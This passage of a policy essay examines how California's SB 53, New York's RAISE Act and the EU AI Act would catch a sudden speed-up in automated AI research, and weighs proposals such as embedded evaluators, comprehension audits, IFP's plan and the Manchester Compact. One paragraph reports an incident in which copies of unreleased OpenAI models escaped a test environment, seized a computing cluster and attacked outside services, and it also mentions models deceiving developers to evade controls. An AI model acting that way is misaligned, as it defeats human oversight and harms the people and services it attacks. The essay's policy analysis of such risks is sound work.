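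| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size, which would probably worry more about the publicity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every 13 minutes.

### One doubling under three laws

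Suppose a large American developer gives its staff an unreleased model on December 7, 2026, and the developer's research speed doubles that day. Nobody is hurt, and the company plans to release the model in June 2027. The company could comply with all three laws without reporting the doubling to anyone.

In California, the first report of the doubling might be a risk summary in early March. The summary has to cover catastrophic risk but not speed, so a company that judged the risk to be low could leave the doubling out. If the company made no new assessment, it would have nothing to summarise, though it would still have to follow its own published framework.

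The company would have no duties under New York law until January 1. After that, its duties would be much like those in California. The 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents would not apply, because faster research is not a safety incident.

The European Commission might already know that the model existed, since a company has to notify the Commission once it knows that a training run will pass 10^25 operations. The notice would show the model's size but not what the model had done for research. The code's full report is due only when the model goes on the market in June. By then the company would have done as much research as it used to do in a year. The AI Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so most of these duties might not apply to a model that a company never meant to sell.

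The code does ask companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level of their existing models, so a careful company might have warned the Commission before December. The estimate is the closest thing in current law to a dated forecast, which Anthropic's threshold lacks.

An employee could also come forward. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed the doubling but did not work on risk would not be protected.

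The laws can miss much more dramatic events. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a closed test environment, take over a computing cluster and attack outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' report, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Most categories in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the company could dispute.

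### The employees' letter

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, two weeks after the date that Anthropic's August risk report describes. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories at publication, which later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen.

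The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it did not call for a stop or a pause. According to IFP, the request was general enough to cover many policies, and the letter gave no specific evidence for its claims.

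This vagueness probably helped it gather signatures, because people who wanted strict limits and people who wanted only a research programme could both sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. But a laboratory can report its own pace without slowing down, and those reports would give any later agreement a baseline.

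### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. A month earlier, the public version of Anthropic's risk report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Amodei gave no figure, but his warning was much plainer and came seven weeks before METR published its findings.

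Amodei proposed three steps:

- every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety work an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

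The first step would shorten detection lag the most. In the example, an evaluator working inside the company could learn of the new model on December 7 and hear within days that research had sped up. The response would then depend on whom the evaluator could tell. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But a bank supervisor answers to a public authority with legal powers, while METR has depended on each company's consent. An embedded evaluator needs the right to warn a regulator without the company's approval.

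In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone. A rule that preserved the current ranking would benefit the leader. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the limits, but a weak argument against inspecting it.

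By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would need much better measurement than anyone has now. METR's index-based estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so a company accused of breaking a limit of 2 times could easily dispute the figure.

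### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP's plan, published on August 6, contains 23 recommendations. The first is to ask companies to share information about the automation of their research. Many of the items resemble Chan and colleagues' metrics, but two additions are particularly useful. One is how a company divides its experimental computing power between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people. If AI's share rose from 10 to 60 per cent, AI would have taken over part of the job of choosing what to try, which Anthropic's fixed tests leave to people. The other is the difference in ability between a company's internal models and its public ones, which would show how much a chart of released models was missing.

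This disclosure would be voluntary. IFP recommends legal mandates only for information about managing risk, such as safety frameworks and incidents. That would keep the law narrow, but the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer. The plan would therefore work best for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish a lot.

For the mandatory part, IFP points to three bills in Congress. One, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. Companies would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, much as SB 53 requires in California. Another, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would protect staff who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law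 or dangers to public safety.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to covering the example. It would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. But the company's staff asked the new model for help, so its lawyers could argue that nothing it did was unprompted. Deleting those two words would make the bill much more useful for observing the software loop.

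IFP also wants to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre for testing AI, with at least $84 million a year. It had earlier recommended 184 staff. Some of the staff would work inside frontier companies, where they could learn directly about major research projects and internal models. CAISI would also draft guidelines on how much risk from automated research is acceptable and what should happen when that limit is passed. IFP suggests responding by shifting people and computing power to safety research or to deploying existing AI, so that work would not have to stop.

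### Telling the public directly

Cotra's proposal to publish internal benchmark scores every quarter relies less on a government office, because any researcher could check the scores for changes.

In the example, doubling the speed of research would make overall progress about 1.67 times as fast by Greenblatt's conversion, because a third of progress comes from larger training runs. The company would therefore still be below Anthropic's threshold. If its index normally rose by 15.5 points a year, the index would now gain an extra 0.86 points each month relative to the old trend. The scores published in early March would be about 2.6 points above trend, which is less than the assumed measurement error of 3.4 points. The June scores would be 5.2 points above trend, which is more than that error.

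So the public would have reasonable evidence after about six months, around the time the company released the model. Publishing every month would help only a little, because the excess would not be larger than the error until early April. Cotra's other measure, the fraction of code changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed, might jump within weeks. Including it in the calendar would give a much earlier warning, although it would not show how much faster the models were improving.

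Publishing the scores would also let Epoch AI, rival companies and academics look for suspicious trends. California's summaries go to an emergency office that spends much of its time on wildfires and earthquakes, and somebody there would have to recognise such a trend if a summary contained one.

### Do people still understand the work?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing the researchers instead of the models. An outside auditor picks a recent piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies the code and records. The auditor then questions the people responsible, at short notice, in an oral examination of perhaps ninety minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

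Between them, they have to explain in depth how the work was designed, what the code does and why they made their main decisions. They need a good working knowledge of the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody knows.

The group can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work, including internal releases, until its people have caught up. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Individuals face no discipline, so they have less reason to bluff.

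The case for the audits rests partly on data from more than 2,000 open-source AI code repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the earlier rate for code with no sign of AI use, and to 36 per cent for code with signs of it.

Multiplying the increase in code by the fall in comments suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, perhaps slightly more. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of code, but it suggests that reviewers are no less diligent and have far more code to read. The problem is probably worse at frontier laboratories, where AI writes most of the code.

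The number of audits needed follows the same formula as the number of random checks of a training run. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

Spotting a trend is harder. Suppose a company runs 17 audits a quarter, and an evaluator raises an alarm if there are four or more failures. If the true failure rate is 10 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is about 8 per cent. If the rate has risen to 25 per cent, the chance of detecting the rise is only about 65 per cent. A single quarter's audits could therefore miss a serious loss of understanding, and the evaluator would do better to combine several quarters or concentrate on suspicious work.

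A rising failure rate in comprehension audits would show that human review would not remain reliable for much longer. The audits would not detect the doubling itself, since researchers can work twice as fast and still understand what they do.

The paper proposes a pilot of at least 22 audits. Two outside auditors would work for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, and the laboratory's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to set up access. No frontier company has tried it yet. If nobody failed, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy. One solution would be to include a few teams that had just inherited a departed colleague's project and did not know it well yet, since a good test should detect their lack of understanding.

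### Staff, delays and foreign companies

Repeating METR's assessment at five companies every quarter would take about a dozen people, or 7 per cent of the 184 staff IFP proposes for CAISI, so money is a small obstacle. IFP's budget comes to about $84 million, or $457,000 per staff member, including equipment and contracts. Anthropic alone spends more than $84 million a day on computing and infrastructure.

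Finding the dozen is harder because an auditor has to know enough about training large models to notice an evasive answer, and the companies want to hire anyone who does. A federal office, three states and the European Commission would all be looking for the same people. The states would do better to share one technical team, or accept the same report, than to build separate teams. Embedding outside evaluators also avoids government pay scales, though the evaluators still need funding that doesn't come from the companies they inspect.

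Legislation is slow too. California's SB 53 was introduced on January 7, 2025, according to the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* in AGORA's database of AI laws, and took effect just under a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about eighteen months before its start date. A federal bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 if it moved as fast as California's. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028.

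In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) expect AI to advance faster than governments can currently act. They ask the laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with independent verification, while governments work on stronger measures.

Even reports required by law can be out of date when they arrive. If a company had to report an acceleration within 72 hours, that period would start only when the company concluded that it had sped up, and even Anthropic needed months to reach that conclusion. A better trigger is an event with a definite date, such as the day a new model becomes available to most of a company's staff. The company could send its benchmark scores within 72 hours of that day without judging whether anything had accelerated. In the example, a regulator would have the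 first scores by December 10 and could update the trend with each new model.

Reporting laws are harder to apply to foreign companies. The EU can regulate anyone who sells a model there, and California can reach companies that do business in the state, but neither can make a Chinese laboratory report on a model that it uses only in China. IFP would have American intelligence agencies collect information on Chinese laboratories' executives, research leads and computer systems. That might reveal an acceleration, but the agencies could hardly publish how they detected it.

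This gap is a much better argument against limits on research than against reporting. A limit could let a company outside the agreement take the lead, whereas a quarterly report requires a few weeks of staff time from an American company.

### Burdens, secrets and unproven indicators

Sceptics of mandatory reporting can make a strong case. Nobody has shown that these indicators predict danger. The best-tested method of detecting acceleration in a public index gave false alarms 38 per cent of the time, and Anthropic changed its own definition of dramatic acceleration three times in five months. A law might require companies to spend their experts' time on figures that turn out to be useless. The figures could also help competitors, or foreign governments that break into the regulator's computers.

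The burden of reporting is the weakest part of this case. The laws apply to a handful of very large companies, METR's investigation took about half a year of one person's work, and companies already collect most of the data to manage their own research. The burden would grow if every state required a different form, which is an argument for a single federal standard.

Secrecy is a more serious concern. IFP replies that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. It argues that the public interest in company-specific figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity, but it would let companies withhold recent breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. Judging by its redactions of METR's report, Anthropic applies a different standard for what to withhold.

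The two positions are easier to reconcile if companies separate results from methods. A rival that hears a company's research has become twice as fast learns that large gains are possible, which is useful, but not how to get them. A company could publish the speed-up, the share of code that AI reviews and the date each model reached its staff, and show its methods only to an evaluator bound to keep them confidential. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets from their published documents, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Companies may redact too much, so someone independent should be able to read the full text and judge whether the redactions are fair.

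The remaining objection, that the indicators are unproven, is correct, but outsiders can't test them without data. They would need several years of figures from several companies to learn which indicators moved before progress sped up, and they can't recover the data later for quarters that go unreported. It would be sensible to require a few figures that are easy to collect now, let the requirement expire after perhaps three years, and renew it only for the figures that proved informative. Attaching automatic penalties or pauses to any of them would be premature.

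### Washington and the Manchester Compact

The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would show its new framework for evaluating advanced models only to participating companies, leaving researchers and American allies to guess how it worked. Officials could still learn from secret evaluations, but outsiders could not check whether those evaluations measured automated research.

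On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves".

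The accord still gives reporting some support. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and a company that has promised audits will find it awkward to refuse one. But a promise without a deadline or a penalty is easiest to break when competition is most intense. States may be the most realistic source of a binding rule in the next year. They could add a model's first internal use to the events that companies already have to report.

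The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter (December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

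The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could cover laboratories that Californian and EU laws cannot. The two countries have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, and Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is not a member. The compact's planned disclosure concerns risks and incidents, as the existing laws do, so the company in the example could comply without disclosing its research speed. Britain could close this gap while the text is still a draft by asking each country to have its companies report the date and benchmark scores of every new internal model.
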